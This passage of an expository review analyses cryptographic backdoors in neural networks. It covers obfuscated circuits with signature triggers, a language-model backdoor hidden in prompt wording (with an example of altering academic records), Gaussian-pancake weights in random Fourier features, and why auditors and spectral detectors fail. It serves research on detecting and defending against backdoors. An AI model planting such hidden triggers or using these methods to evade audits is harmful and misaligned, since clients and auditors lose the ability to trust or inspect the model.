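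Let $p_{\text{honest}}$ and $p_{\text{backdoored}}$ be the probabilities that the auditor reports a backdoor in an honest network and in a backdoored one. The two steps together give

$$|p_{\text{honest}}-p_{\text{backdoored}}|\le 2^{-128}+\varepsilon_{\text{iO}}+\varepsilon_{\text{PRG}},$$

where the last two terms are the largest advantages that an efficient algorithm can achieve against the obfuscator and the generator. Both are negligible as the security parameters grow.

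In the published proof, the first test is $\mathrm{PRG}(s)=\mathrm{PRG}(r)$, which must be a slip. The string $r$ is twice as long as a seed, so the generator cannot take it as input. If $r$ were a seed, the added code would always be reachable and the first step would fail.

The proof does not use the security of the signature scheme, so even an auditor who had stolen the signing key could not tell whether the network contains the verifier. A client who has the original trained network $C$ also cannot tell whether the obfuscated version contains a backdoor, because the guarantee of iO holds even against someone who knows both circuits.

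With the obfuscator's random numbers and $C$, however, the client could repeat the last two steps and compare the result with the delivered network bit by bit. The theorem therefore covers a client who sees all the finished weights, but not one who can check the whole process. The random-features backdoor is stronger in this respect, because it stays undetectable even when the client sees the random numbers the trainer claims to have used.

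### Why a hard logic puzzle is not enough

Kalavasis and colleagues explain the need for a generator by considering a simpler design. The circuit stores a logical formula, such as "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $c$)", and the backdoor opens when the input's low bits make the formula true. If the formula has no solution, the added code never runs and iO hides it. If the trainer knows a solution, the backdoor works. Deciding whether a large formula has a solution is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which most computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve in general. That general difficulty does not guarantee that an auditor would be unable to tell the two cases apart for the particular formula in the circuit.

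But the belief about SAT is only that every efficient algorithm fails on some formulas, and different algorithms may fail on different formulas. If the trainer uses a particular fixed formula, some auditor's program already contains the solution, and that auditor finds the backdoor immediately. The trainer therefore needs to choose the formula at random, using a procedure that defeats every efficient auditor. Nobody has shown that the worst-case hardness of SAT guarantees that such a procedure exists.

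Whether a string $r$ has a matching seed under a pseudorandom generator can be written as a logical formula whose variables are the bits of the seed. If $r=\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$, the formula has a solution that the trainer knows, but if $r$ is random, it almost certainly has none. Because the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of formula.

### What the signature adds

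The backdoor would be just as hard to detect if the circuit tested only the seed. But every backdoored loan application would contain $s^*$ in the same place, and a customer who bought one could copy the seed into a friend's application. The signature prevents this, as in the 2022 backdoor, because it is valid only for the leading bits of one application.

Kalavasis and colleagues remark that non-replicability depends on obfuscation, since anyone who inspected the unobfuscated network could see the signature scheme's secret key. This appears to be a mistake, because the circuit contains only the verification key, as in the 2022 signature backdoor. Someone who read the unobfuscated network would know that it has a backdoor but could not use it.

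A careless trainer might expose the seed by storing $s^*$ and having the network compute $\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$, but someone who read the seed would still lack a valid signature. The trainer needs obfuscation only to keep the client from noticing the backdoor.

### A loan form with twenty numbers

Suppose a loan form has 20 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the circuit reads 48 bits of each. The first 16 bits of each number are leading bits and the other 32 are low bits. The leading bits form a message of $20\times16=320$ bits. The low bits total $20\times32=640$ bits, exactly enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. The low bits of the first four numbers can hold the seed, and those of the other sixteen can hold the signature.

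Overwriting the low bits changes each number by less than $2^{-16}$ of its range. (The published proof gives half this value because it sums a series incorrectly.) If the form accepts salaries up to 1,000,000 dollars, a salary changes by less than 15.26 dollars, which is too little to look suspicious to anyone at the bank. For an applicant who earns 52,340 dollars, the altered salary lies between about 52,337.65 and 52,352.91 dollars, whatever the seed and signature are.

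The last of the 48 bits corresponds to less than four billionths of a dollar, and no ordinary form records salaries that precisely. With amounts rounded to the cent, each number has only $10^8$ possible values, or about 26.6 bits. All 20 numbers together then hold about 531 bits, too few for the seed and signature even if the trainer overwrites the entire form. To fit both while keeping each change below 15.26 dollars, the trainer would need a form with 61 such numbers.

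This backdoor also depends on the number format. The common 64-bit format for real numbers has 53 bits of precision, which is enough for this example, but the 32-bit format has only 24. A bank that rounds its inputs for ordinary reasons may therefore accidentally disable the backdoor, much as deliberately added noise would.

Photographs suit the construction better. Even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values, and the seed and signature fit in the last bits of 640 of them.

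### Precision

Both conversions between networks and circuits introduce small errors. Let $L$ measure how sensitive the network is: if no input number changes by more than $\delta$, the score changes by at most $L\delta$. The circuit ignores everything after the first $k$ bits of each number, so its score differs from the network's by at most

$$\frac{L}{2^k}.$$

With $L=1{,}000$ and $k=48$, this is about $3.6\times10^{-12}$.

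Converting the circuit back into a network is harder, because the output of a network of rectified linear units changes continuously, while the bits of a number jump between 0 and 1. For example, the first binary digit after the point changes from 0 to 1 between 0.4999 and 0.5001. To compute this digit, the converted network subtracts 1/2 from the number, multiplies the difference by a large factor ($2^{56}$ for the loan form), and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. The result is exactly 0 or 1 unless the number is extremely close to 1/2, where it can be a fraction.

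Kalavasis and colleagues handle these fractions with a method from earlier work on the complexity of gradient descent. The network makes $2n+1$ copies of the input, each shifted slightly further upward, runs the circuit on every copy, and returns the median score. The loan form has 20 numbers, so it needs 41 copies. Each number can be too close to a threshold in at most one copy, which leaves at least 21 copies with clean bits. The median therefore lies within the range of those copies' scores. The drawback is that the network contains the obfuscated circuit 41 times.

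The conversion is accurate if nearby inputs give similar scores. Suppose that the circuit's score changes by at most $\varepsilon$ whenever no number changes by more than $2^{-k}$. The converted network then stays within $2\varepsilon$ of the circuit. For an honest circuit, $\varepsilon=3L/2^k$ is large enough, so the final network differs from the original by at most

$$\frac{L}{2^k}+\frac{6L}{2^k}=\frac{7L}{2^k}.$$

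In the example, the error is about $2.5\times10^{-11}$. It can change a loan decision only if the score is almost exactly 1/2, and each extra bit of precision halves the error.

The published proof applies the same smoothness condition to the backdoored circuit, but the condition does not hold there because changing the last bit of a signature makes it invalid, and the score jumps from $c$ back to the honest score. The backdoor still works because every bit after the $k$-th is zero in a backdoored input, so each number is the smallest one with its first $k$ bits. The upward shifts cover at most half the distance to the next $k$-bit number. In the example, 40 of the 41 copies therefore contain the correct seed and signature, and the median score is $c$.

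Rounding errors don't affect undetectability either. An auditor could use a public procedure to convert the obfuscated circuit into the network, so they can learn nothing from the network that they couldn't learn from the circuit, even if they submit fractions instead of bits.

The formal definition of non-replicability needs a small correction. It should treat two inputs as identical if they agree in their first $k$ bits. Otherwise, a customer can take a purchased input, add an amount too small to change those bits, and get an input that still triggers the backdoor and counts as new. The customer gains nothing of value, since it is still the same loan application.

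### An earlier use of obfuscation

Moitra, Mossel and Sandon gave a related construction in *Spoofing Generalization* (2021), before the 2022 definitions. They asked whether a client who has only a model's training data can tell that the model works on new data. In one of their examples, a pharmaceutical company publishes a model that recommends one of two drugs, and doctors cannot afford another clinical study to check it.

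In one construction, a dishonest trainer produces a model that always fits the training data perfectly. Half the time, the model is also correct on all other inputs. The rest of the time, it is correct on only half of the inputs overall, no better than chance. No efficient test of the model and the training data can distinguish the two cases with more than two-thirds accuracy. The result assumes that the client can recognise valid inputs but cannot generate new ones with their correct labels. Otherwise the client could measure the error rate.

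The construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and unique signatures, which are digital signatures where each message has exactly one valid signature. Nearly every valid input outside the training set contains a signature that the client has not seen. The proof must show that obfuscation hides how the model treats these inputs, even though the good and bad models behave differently on them.

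Suppose two programs $M_0$ and $M_1$ differ only on inputs that contain the signature of one message. A third program can, on those inputs, copy $M_0$ if the first bit of the signature is 0 and $M_1$ if it is 1. Because the message has only one valid signature, the third program computes the same function as one of the two. Anyone who could tell the obfuscated versions of $M_0$ and $M_1$ apart could obfuscate the third program, test it, and learn the first bit. Repeating this for the other bits would reveal the whole signature, which amounts to a forgery.

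Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result without any cryptographic assumption. For any fixed exponent $c$, a trainer who can do more computation than the client can fool every test that takes about $n^c$ steps.

Their bad model is useless on most new inputs, whereas a backdoored model is as accurate as an honest one and misbehaves only when someone activates the backdoor. In that respect a backdoor is harder to catch, because the client could not find it even with unlimited fresh data. But both constructions use obfuscation to hide a program's behaviour, so both face the same objection about what an honest model looks like.

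### The change of baseline

Goldwasser and colleagues, who were asking about natural training procedures, wrote in 2022 that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) are "not strong enough to yield white-box undetectability". iO alone cannot hide a change in the network's outputs, and an auditor could immediately reject an obfuscated network because it looks nothing like the result of ordinary training.

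Kalavasis and colleagues use the generator to hide the changed outputs. They assume that honest trainers also obfuscate their networks, so the backdoored network's odd appearance doesn't give it away. The 2024 theorem is therefore compatible with the 2022 statement. Goldwasser and colleagues had asked whether a backdoor for a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable, and the theorem settles this only if obfuscation counts as a natural part of training.

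They had already raised this issue about Moitra and colleagues' obfuscated models, writing that these do not look like the output of natural training algorithms. Bogdanov and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2024 work, calling its honest models contrived. Choudhary and colleagues describe the result more generously, as a way to plant backdoors in arbitrary neural networks. The trainer can indeed start with an arbitrary network, but always gives the client an obfuscated one.

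Some restriction on the training procedure is unavoidable. If training uses no randomness and the client has the same data as the trainer, the client can compute the only possible honest model and compare the weights. An obfuscator adds randomness to any training procedure, so even a fixed network has many possible honest versions.

But the baseline must be something an honest trainer would have reason to use. Suppose all honest trainers added the test $\mathrm{PRG}(s)=r$ to their networks in plain view, with a random $r$. A dishonest trainer could use $r=\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$ instead, and no efficient auditor could tell the difference. This would be a white-box undetectable backdoor without any obfuscation, but the result would be worthless because an honest trainer has no reason to include a test that no input can pass.

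iO improves on this by letting honest trainers leave the test out. They only have to obfuscate their networks and pad them to the right size. The example also bears on a question that Kalavasis and colleagues leave open, whether tools weaker than iO would suffice. For a sufficiently artificial baseline, a pseudorandom generator is enough, so the question is interesting only for a baseline that honest trainers might plausibly use.

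Kalavasis and colleagues do not list the padding among the steps of their pipeline. Without it, the backdoored circuit would be larger than the honest one by the size of the generator and the signature verifier, and its obfuscated version would probably be larger too. The honest trainer must therefore add enough useless gates to match the size of the backdoored circuit. A firm might do this anyway to hide the size of its network, but that is a weaker motive than protecting the weights.

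A client could try to forbid padding by setting a strict size limit, but this may not help. If the trainer can find a slightly smaller circuit that computes the same function as $C$, the backdoor can go into the space saved, and the same proof applies. A classifier for handwritten digits needs about 40 million gates, so the trainer would have to save only 2.5 percent of them to fit a million-gate backdoor. Circuits that a program generates from a network probably contain at least that much waste.

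### Would an honest firm obfuscate?

Kalavasis and colleagues defend the baseline by pointing out that firms have secrets to protect. A network's weights can reveal how a company built it and sometimes part of the training data, and competitors could reuse parts of the network for other tasks. Many developers of large language models therefore keep the weights of their best models private and only answer queries. If they could obfuscate the models, they could give them to customers, who would pay for the computing themselves. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code.

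Companies have a real motive to keep their weights secret, but iO is not a natural way to do it. Machine code runs at full speed, while iO is far too slow for any useful network. A company can instead keep its weights secret by running the model on its own servers, as the language-model companies in this argument do. Its clients then have only query access, and the 2022 signature backdoor is already undetectable to them without obfuscation. The newer theorem matters only when the trainer gives the client the network itself but hides how it works.

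Kalavasis and colleagues also overstate the secrecy that iO provides. They say that successful obfuscation would prevent customers from learning more than they could from the model's inputs and outputs, but only ideal obfuscation would guarantee that. They acknowledge that even good obfuscation does not prevent attacks that extract private information from a model's answers.

A bank that pays for a loan classifier is in a strong position to demand the ordinary weights. If the bank accepts an obfuscated network instead, it should trust that network no more than one it can only query, because reading the obfuscated weights doesn't assure the bank that there is no backdoor. The result is more convincing as a warning against accepting obfuscated networks than as evidence that ordinary networks can hide backdoors.

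### Language models

In a language model, the input is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are no low bits to overwrite. Kalavasis and colleagues instead conceal the seed in the wording of the prompt. They assume a steganographic function, a pair of algorithms that hide a message inside another message and recover it. The first, Hide, takes a prompt $t$ and a string of bits $b$ and returns an altered prompt. The second, Reveal, recovers the bits:

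$$\mathrm{Reveal}(\mathrm{Hide}(t,b))=b.$$

They do not construct such a function, but give an example based on typing errors. Each word in a dictionary has a standard spelling that stands for 0 and a common misspelling that stands for 1. A random 128-bit seed would need 128 such words, about 64 of them misspelled, which a reader would certainly notice. Choosing between synonyms would be less conspicuous but would still take a fairly long prompt.

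The trainer prepares two complete models, one honest and one malicious, and combines them in a circuit. The circuit applies Reveal to each prompt and tests whether the generator maps the result to the stored string $r$. If it does, the circuit returns the malicious model's output. Otherwise, it returns the honest model's output. The trainer then obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that a student could use such a backdoor to alter academic records through an automated assistant.

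The proof of undetectability is the same as before. Here the added code is the malicious model, which almost certainly never runs when $r$ is random.

The padding is much harder to justify here than for a classifier, because this backdoor contains an entire second language model, while a classifier's only has to return a constant. If the two models are equally large, an honest trainer would have to pad the circuit to more than twice its original size before obfuscating it. A smaller malicious model would need less padding, but would also be less capable.

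A useful trigger would need to keep the altered prompt similar to the original and preserve the user's request, but the formal definition requires neither. A function that replaced the whole prompt with a coded seed would satisfy the definition, and the theorem would still hold, but the trigger would be obvious and the malicious model would not receive the request.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the backdoor stays active throughout a longer answer. A language model produces one token at a time and adds each token to the text it reads next. The theorem guarantees that the malicious model responds to the altered prompt, but Reveal might not find the seed once the answer has begun, so the honest model might produce the rest of the answer after the first token. A trainer could avoid this by having Reveal read only a fixed part of the prompt, as long as that part stays within the text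 the model can read at once.

The language-model backdoor also lacks non-replicability. In the loan form, the signature covers the leading bits and is stored in the low bits, so inserting it does not change the message it signs. By contrast, hiding a signature in a prompt changes the words it is supposed to sign. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore leave the signature out and say it is unclear how to define non-replicability for language models.

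The typing-error scheme might solve this if the trainer signed the prompt with its spelling corrected and hid the signature in the misspellings, since these do not affect the corrected text. But a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature would together require 640 suitable words. The published version has no signature, so anyone who obtains one activated prompt and knows how the encoding works can recover the seed and use it in any other prompt.

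## Backdoors hidden in the random numbers used for training

A trainer can also hide a backdoor without obfuscating the network, even from a client who reads every weight. The second method in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper works for networks with one hidden layer of random features, whose weights the trainer draws at random and does not update. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in the random draws. This avoids the main objection to the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues, because the honest baseline is a training method that people already use.

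### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. For inputs with $D$ coordinates, the trainer draws $m$ weight vectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and $m$ phases $b_1,\dots,b_m$ between 0 and 1. Each pair defines one feature:

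$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Training fits only the output weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$, and the network returns the sign of $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$.

Random waves are useful because together they measure distance. Averaged over the random draws, the product $2\phi_i(x)\phi_i(y)$ equals

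$$e^{-2\pi^2\|x-y\|^2},$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. With enough features, a simple linear classifier on top of them behaves much like a kernel method that uses this measure of similarity. For a fixed accuracy, $m$ has to grow slightly faster than $D$.

### Flipping every feature at once

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $\omega$ as the backdoor key. The trainer then draws the weight vectors from a distribution that looks normal, but $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ is always very close to a half-integer, such as 12.5 or −6.5. The phases and output weights come from the honest procedure.

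To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds $\omega$ to the input. Write $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle=k_i+\tfrac12+\eta_i$, where $k_i$ is a whole number and $\eta_i$ is a tiny error. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\phi_i(x+\omega)&=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i+\eta_i)+(2k_i+1)\pi\big)\\&=-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i+\eta_i)\big)\\&\approx-\phi_i(x),\end{aligned}$$

because adding an odd multiple of $\pi$ to an angle reverses the sign of its cosine. For example, if $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i=3.1$, the feature is $\cos(6.2\pi)\approx0.81$. With $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle=-6.5$, the sum drops to −3.4 and the feature becomes $\cos(-6.8\pi)\approx-0.81$.

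Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum also changes sign, whatever the output weights are. The backdoor therefore works even if the client insists on an output layer trained with a certified robust method. Adding $\omega$ again restores the original class, since the two half-integers add up to a whole number. Because the key reverses whatever decision the network would have made, the bank's dishonest trainer would sell it only to applicants whom the network would otherwise reject.

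The small errors $\eta_i$ could matter for an input whose score is nearly zero. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume a margin, meaning that when the vector of output weights has length 1, the score of every valid input differs from zero by at least one over some polynomial in $m$. If no $|\eta_i|$ exceeds $\eta$, the errors shift the score by at most $2\pi\eta\sqrt m$. With 90,000 features and a margin of 0.1, for instance, $\eta=0.00005$ is small enough. The guarantee covers only inputs that have the margin. For inputs very close to the boundary, the trainer could instead use ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples.

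### Weights in thin layers

The weights can satisfy this condition and still look normal because an honest weight vector needs only a small change to meet it. Suppose that $\omega$ has length 20. For an honest weight vector $g$, $\langle g,\omega\rangle$ is a normal random number with standard deviation 20, so it usually lies between −40 and 40. Half-integers are 1 apart, so $\langle g,\omega\rangle$ is always within 0.5 of one. Moving $g$ by at most $0.5/20=0.025$ in the direction of $\omega$, or directly away from it, is therefore enough to make $\langle g,\omega\rangle$ a half-integer. This move is tiny compared with the length of $g$, which is about 100 if $g$ has 10,000 entries.

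Someone who knows the direction of $\omega$ can see that the tampered weights lie in thin parallel layers, called Gaussian pancakes. In every direction perpendicular to $\omega$, the weights are exactly normally distributed. In most other directions the layers blur together, so an auditor who plots the weights from the wrong angle sees an ordinary round cloud.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

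The difficulty of finding the layers comes from a problem that Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Continuous LWE*. It is a version of learning with errors (LWE) for real numbers. The solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a normal random vector with $n$ entries and

$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1.$$

The direction $s$ is a secret vector of length 1, $\gamma$ is a known number, and $e$ is a small random error. "Mod 1" means the solver sees only the fractional part. The task is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Keeping only the pairs with $z$ close to 1/2 gives vectors $y$ for which $\gamma\langle y,s\rangle$ is close to a half-integer. These vectors are the tampered weights, with $\omega=\gamma s$.

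Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in any lattice. This is a worst-case guarantee, because a method that works on randomly chosen secrets would also work on the hardest lattices. The proof requires $\gamma$ to be at least about $\sqrt n$ and the error to be at least one over a polynomial.

The proof shows how a solver for Continuous LWE helps us find short lattice vectors. Let $L$ be a lattice and $L^*$ its dual, the set of points whose inner product with every point of $L$ is a whole number. Suppose we want to find the point $u$ of $L^*$ closest to a given point $t$, and let $v=t-u$. For any $y$ in $L$, the number $\langle y,u\rangle$ is whole, so $\langle y,v\rangle$ has the same fractional part as $\langle y,t\rangle$, which we can compute without knowing $v$. With some added noise, random points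 of $L$ paired with these fractional parts become samples of Continuous LWE whose secret direction is the direction of $v$, so a solver helps us find $v$. A quantum procedure then uses such solutions to produce shorter and shorter lattice vectors.

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) removed the quantum step. In *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, they turn ordinary LWE samples into continuous ones by adding noise to smooth out the whole numbers, replacing each uniform entry with a normally distributed number that has the same fractional part, and then rescaling and rotating the secret. Together with earlier work on LWE, this means an efficient solver for continuous LWE would give a non-quantum algorithm for a worst-case lattice problem.

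### From an auditor to a lattice algorithm

Suppose an auditor can tell backdoored networks from honest ones. Somebody who wants to solve Continuous LWE can first select samples as above, which leaves $m$ vectors with $d$ entries each that are either normal or arranged in layers. They can then use the auditor to find out which:

1. Choose $d$ of the network's $D$ input coordinates at random. Put the entries of the unknown vectors there and fill the other coordinates with fresh normal numbers.
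2. Draw the phases and train the output layer on the client's data.
3. Give the network to the auditor.

The network is exactly an honest one if the vectors were normally distributed, and exactly a backdoored one if they came in layers. An auditor who can tell the networks apart can therefore tell the two kinds of vectors apart with the same advantage. This holds even if the auditor asks for the training data and the random draws, since the person who built the network can hand over both, so the client would need assurance that the draws were honest.

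Step 1 also makes the key sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Goldwasser and colleagues choose $d=D^{1/c}$ for a whole number $c$, which gives a key with $D^{1/c}$ nonzero entries and length

$$2\sqrt d=2D^{1/(2c)}.$$

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has $D=10{,}000$. With $c=2$, the key has 100 nonzero entries and length $2\sqrt{100}=20$. If it were not restricted to a few coordinates, it would change all 10,000 pixels and have length 200.

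A sparser key is also less secure, because the lattice problem behind it has dimension $d$, here 100, rather than 10,000. With $c=4$, the key has a length of about 6.3 but only ten nonzero entries, and lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy. The theorem avoids this by letting $D$ grow without limit, so that even $D^{1/4}$ eventually becomes large. The lattice-based encryption standard ML-KEM uses dimensions of 512 and above. A key with 512 nonzero entries would change about 5 percent of the pixels and have length 45.

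The key can be shorter under stronger assumptions. Gupte and colleagues show that Continuous LWE stays hard for sparse secrets and a smaller $\gamma$, and note that a backdoor can then make smaller changes to its inputs. If LWE is hard even for nearly exponential-time algorithms, $\gamma$ needs to grow only slightly faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

### Why spectral detectors fail

A spectral detector, such as the one by Tran and colleagues, looks for a direction in which the data vary unusually. Along the secret direction, the weights follow a bell curve cut into thin layers, which are so close together that the overall spread hardly changes. The calculation by Bruna and colleagues shows that the difference in variance shrinks like $e^{-2\pi^2\gamma^2}$, apart from a small factor. (They use normally distributed numbers with a different variance, so the constant in their formula looks different.)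 For a key of length 20, the variance along the key differs from 1 by less than $10^{-3400}$, which is far too little to detect with the number of weights in any network.

The same formula limits how short a key can be without becoming detectable. An auditor can detect the layers from the variance using about $e^{C\gamma^2}$ weight vectors, for some constant $C$. This number would be polynomial in $n$ if $\gamma$ grew no faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the short keys of Gupte and colleagues are close to the limit.

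Bruna and colleagues also proved, without any assumption about lattices, that a wide class of other methods fails. An algorithm that uses only approximate averages of functions of the weights needs exponentially many averages when $\gamma$ is of order $\sqrt n$. This class includes many common statistical tests, but not every efficient algorithm.

If every $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ were exactly a half-integer, an auditor could recover the key $\omega$ with LLL, a standard algorithm for finding fairly short lattice vectors. LLL would find whole-number multiples of the weight vectors that nearly cancel out when added. Their sum would be so short that its inner product with $\omega$ would have to be close to zero, which removes the ambiguity of the fractional part and leaves an ordinary linear equation for $\omega$. Enough such equations reveal the key. Small errors in the inner products prevent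 this attack because the multiples are huge and magnify the errors. The trainer therefore needs errors large enough to defeat LLL but small enough that the features still flip reliably. In theory, errors of one over a suitable polynomial meet both requirements.

### The version for rectified linear units

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network whose features are $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)$. The honest trainer draws the weights $g_i$ from a normal distribution, averages the features, and compares the average with a threshold. The dishonest trainer picks a secret unit vector $\nu$ with $k$ nonzero entries and draws weights whose variance along $\nu$ is slightly higher, $1+\theta$ instead of 1. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input.

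The extra variation raises the average because a ReLU cuts off negative values. If $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average feature is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. For an input of length 1 perpendicular to $\nu$, with $\theta=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the variance rises from 1 to $1+4\times2=9$, so the average feature rises from 0.40 to 1.20. The backdoor can turn a denial into an approval but not the reverse.

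Much of the effect does not come from the key, however. Adding any perpendicular vector of length 2 would raise the average to 0.89, since this simple network's output depends on little more than the length of its input. If the client rescales every input to length 1, only the key still raises the average, from 0.40 to about 0.54.

Finding $\nu$ is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the search for a direction of high variance that involves only a few coordinates. Its presumed hardness rests on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a random network of $n$ people in which each pair are friends with probability one half. If $k$ of them are chosen and all made friends with one another, the conjecture holds that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from an ordinary random network when $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. This is a weaker foundation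 than lattices in at least one respect, because checking all groups of slightly more than $2\log_2 n$ people finds the planted group in about $n^{\log n}$ steps, up to constants in the exponent, which is far fewer than an exponential number.

Ordinary spectral detection can fail here because the sample is small. When there are only as many weight vectors as coordinates, chance alone produces directions in which the measured variance is close to 4, so a direction with a true variance of 1.5 does not stand out.

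But the published range of parameters seems too wide. It permits $D=m=10{,}000$, $k=10$ and $\theta=1$, for example, which would give each of the ten secret coordinates a variance of about 1.1. An auditor can estimate each coordinate's variance with a standard error of about 0.014, so these ten would typically lie seven standard errors above the normal value of 1 and reveal the key. To avoid this, the trainer would have to keep $\theta$ well below $k/\sqrt m$ (0.1 in this example), which makes the backdoor much weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction as an illustration and say they did not try to optimise it.

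### What the key is worth

The backdoor for random Fourier features is easy to copy, since a customer can find the key by subtraction. A bank that keeps records might also find the key if an applicant resubmits a rejected application changed only by the alteration, because the key is the difference between the two versions. Collins and colleagues also warn that repeated use could leave a pattern in the logs, even though the model itself looks clean.

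A more basic problem is the size of the change. The nonzero entries of the key are typically about 2, whatever its sparsity. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 2 to one of them puts it out of range. If the client used a scale from 0 to 255, a change of 2 would be invisible, but the honest network could hardly learn anything. Its measure of similarity, $e^{-2\pi^2\|x-y\|^2}$, is already below 0.01 at a distance of 0.5, so it would treat two images that differ by a single grey level in one pixel as unrelated.

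The construction cannot avoid this problem. To hide the layers, the trainer must choose a key $\omega$ with a norm large enough to make $e^{-2\pi^2\|\omega\|^2}$ negligible, and this quantity is also the similarity that an honest network assigns to $x$ and $x+\omega$. Any undetectable key therefore moves the input so far that an honest network would treat the result as unrelated to the original.

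An outsider can exploit this without the key. A random change of length 1, a twentieth of the key's length in the example, scrambles nearly every feature. Unless other training examples lie close to the altered input, the network labels it more or less at random, so an outsider who can query the network needs about two attempts to flip the class. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial examples, but that resistance can only apply to much smaller changes. The calculation supports the objection by Bogdanov and colleagues that outsiders can do better without the key than the trainer does with it. The key does offer certainty on the first attempt, which may matter to a loan applicant who can apply only once.

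The construction also covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. In most neural networks, training changes the random starting weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in those weights could survive. Further work extended the idea to deeper networks.

### An implementation from 2026

Collins and colleagues built the random Fourier features backdoor in September 2026 to see whether it required special cryptographic software. They needed only NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work. Their main test used 64 input coordinates, a key with ten nonzero entries, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples.

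The backdoored model classified 68.8 percent of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 percent for an honest model. The real key flipped 86.9 percent of predictions, and a random fake key of the same kind flipped 48.9 percent. Collins and colleagues take the lower rate for the fake key as evidence that the backdoor responds only to its own key, but it also shows that flipping a prediction often doesn't require the real key.

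They traced the missing 13 percent to the errors $\eta_i$. Their program had set the tolerance to 0.1, the loosest value that met its other conditions, but this is far too large for a sum over 1,200 features. With a tolerance of 0.001, the real key flipped 99.8 to 99.9 percent of predictions and the fake key still flipped about half.

The tighter tolerance makes the weights harder to draw. Collins and colleagues' simpler method generates normal vectors and discards those whose inner product with the key is too far from a half-integer. At a tolerance of 0.1, it kept about one vector in five. For keys with 32 or more nonzero entries and a correspondingly tighter tolerance, it would have needed tens of millions of attempts to fill one network. They derived an exact method that doesn't discard any vectors. It picks a layer at random, with layers near the centre more likely, places the vector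 within that layer, and draws the remaining directions from the normal distribution.

| Setting (64 coordinates, 10 nonzero in the key) | Flipped by the real key | Flipped by a fake key |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 0.1, discarding method, main test | 86.9% | 48.9% |
| Tolerance 0.1, discarding method, repeat | 82.8% | 49.0% |
| Tolerance 0.001, discarding method | 99.8% | 48.8% |
| Tolerance 0.001, exact method | 99.9% | 50.0% |

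To look for traces of the backdoor, they compared the weights with a normal distribution, searched for directions of unusual variance, and compared the outputs of backdoored and honest models. They found no significant difference in any test. They repeated the main comparisons for ten combinations of sizes, with up to 128 coordinates and 40 nonzero entries, and again found no significant difference.

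These results provide little evidence about security because the tests were very unlikely to detect the backdoor. They examined individual weights and overall variance, where even a key with ten nonzero entries leaves almost no trace. Collins and colleagues also compared pairs of honest models and took the lack of differences as a sign that the tests were sensitive enough, but that comparison can only reveal false alarms. A lattice attack on the layers would be more informative, and at these sizes it would probably find the key. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions, chosen for convenience, provide no evidence of cryptographic hardness.

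They also expected detection to become easier as the share of nonzero entries grew. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues suggests it becomes harder, because more nonzero entries raise the dimension of the lattice problem.

### Confidence in the lattice assumption

In August 2026, a draft paper claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which earlier work had linked to LWE. A correct algorithm could have undermined the backdoor's proof of undetectability, along with much of post-quantum cryptography. The claim did not hold up, according to an update in the notes to *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, a Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode about that summer's lattice results.

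For the exact shortest vector problem, the best algorithm with a proven running time had needed about $2^n$ steps in $n$ dimensions since 2015. Hhan (2026) reduced this to about $2^{0.6039n}$ in *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in $2^{0.6039n}$ Time via Mid-point Hessian*, and then to about $2^{n/2}$ in *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in $2^{n/2+o(n)}$ Time* (2026). Both running times are still exponential, so they don't break the assumption behind the theorem. For 100 dimensions, as in the image example, the leading term falls from $2^{100}$ to $2^{50}$, which is feasible on a large computer. Practical attacks already used faster methods without complete proofs, so a key with 100 nonzero entries was never safe.

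The quantum algorithm for structured lattices that Anthropic released in November does not affect the backdoor, whose proof relies on general lattices.

The National Security Agency issued its advisory two days after that release, and some people took it as a response to the lattice results. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since said the agency was referring to separate discoveries. The main post-quantum standards are built on lattices, so the agency's advice is hardly a sign that it has lost confidence in them.

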